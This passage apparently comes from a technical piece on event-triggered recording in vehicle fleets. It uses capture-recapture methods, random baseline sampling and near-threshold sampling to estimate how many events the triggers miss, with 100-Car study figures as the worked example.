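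The 100-Car data allow a test of the method, because the study had other rules that could find what a given pair missed. Forward time-to-collision flagged 58.9% of the valid events, longitudinal acceleration flagged 40.0%, and both flagged 24.2%. The formula gives

58.9 × 40.0 / 24.2 = 97.4

So the estimated total is about 97% of the number of events that all the rules together found, which can't be right because the total can't be smaller than the number already found. The formula predicts that the pair missed 22.7% of the events, but the other rules found 25.3% that the pair had missed. The margin of error doesn't cover the gap, because it allows for chance but not for a flaw in the assumptions. With 9,123 events, the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99%.

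*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions: the population is clearly defined and closed, cases can be matched reliably between sources, the sources are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing in each source. Matching is easy if the recorder stores the names of the triggers that fired. The last two assumptions fail, however, because violent events are more likely than mild ones to set off both rules. The two 100-Car rules also shared a condition, a deceleration of at least 0.5 g with a time-to-collision of four seconds or less, so any event that met it set off both. A sudden swerve without braking may set off neither.

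*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when appearing in one source makes a case more likely to appear in the other. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, and the true number can be much higher. If the two 100-Car rules had a correlation of 0.26 across all events, including those that no rule found, the true total would be one and a half times what the study found, and the observed overlap would be exactly the same.

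*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* uses an alternative, Chao's lower-bound estimator, which such dependence affects less. It estimates the events that both triggers missed from the number that only one captured:

missed by both = (number captured by only one)² / (4 × *m*)

For the 100-Car pair, this is 50.5² / 96.8, or 26.3% of the events that all the rules found. Adding the 74.7% that the pair found gives 101%. This is a more believable lower bound than 97% because it is just above the number of events that all the rules found, but the true total could be higher.

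The French review recommends at least three sources, because testing whether sources depend on each other requires a further source. For a recorder, the third source should be a trigger from a different family. Braking, an OOD score and a cross-check between sensors have fewer causes in common than three motion rules. None of them will help with a condition that sets off no trigger.

### What random baseline recording can find

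Random baseline recording chooses windows independently of every trigger. If the car also logs which triggers fired on each random window, the capture rate is the share of novel random windows on which a trigger fired. It is difficult to find enough novel windows in the random sample.

Suppose the invented fleet saves one window in 1,000 at random. That is 360 clips a day, enough to fill the entire review budget. Of the 36 novel windows a day, the sample would include an average of 0.036, or about one a month. After nine months the reviewers might have ten. If the triggers had fired on six of those, the estimated capture rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%.

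Finding no missed events is also weak evidence that there are none, since the 3/*n* bound applies to missed events as well as false alarms. If a fraction *p* of windows holds a missed event, the chance that *n* random windows hold none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Wurst and colleagues use the same reasoning in the form *n* = log(1 − *C*) / log(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* the share of trials that must succeed.

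A month of baseline recording yields 10,800 windows. If reviewers find no missed event in them, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/10,800, or 100 windows a day across the fleet, although the fleet meets only 36 novel windows a day. Even if the triggers missed every novel window, reviewers would find none in about one month out of three. To show that the fleet misses fewer than 3.6 a day, or one in ten, they would need 300,000 random windows without a miss, which would take more than two years at 360 a day.

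A small random share of recordings is still worth keeping to cover common conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that collect their own data, divides the collection budget into three parts: a baseline of common states, situations where the model is uncertain or does badly, and rare risks and new tasks. For a car, 36 random clips a day would show within a month how much of the fleet's driving takes place at dusk or in rain, and whether a threshold set last year still fits.

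A team can find misses more efficiently by sampling more heavily just below the trigger's threshold. In the cost example, 0.1% of ordinary windows score above the threshold. Each day about 3,240 more ordinary windows score below it but within the top 1%, and about ten novel windows score in the same range. If the cars save one in 100 of these at random, reviewers watch 32 extra clips a day and find about three missed novel windows a month, each representing 100 similar misses. That is three times as many finds as the plain lottery gives, for one eleventh of the reviewing. This works only for misses that score close to the threshold. A window in which a child runs out on a familiar street at noon may score like any other, and then only the lottery or a different kind of trigger can save the clip.
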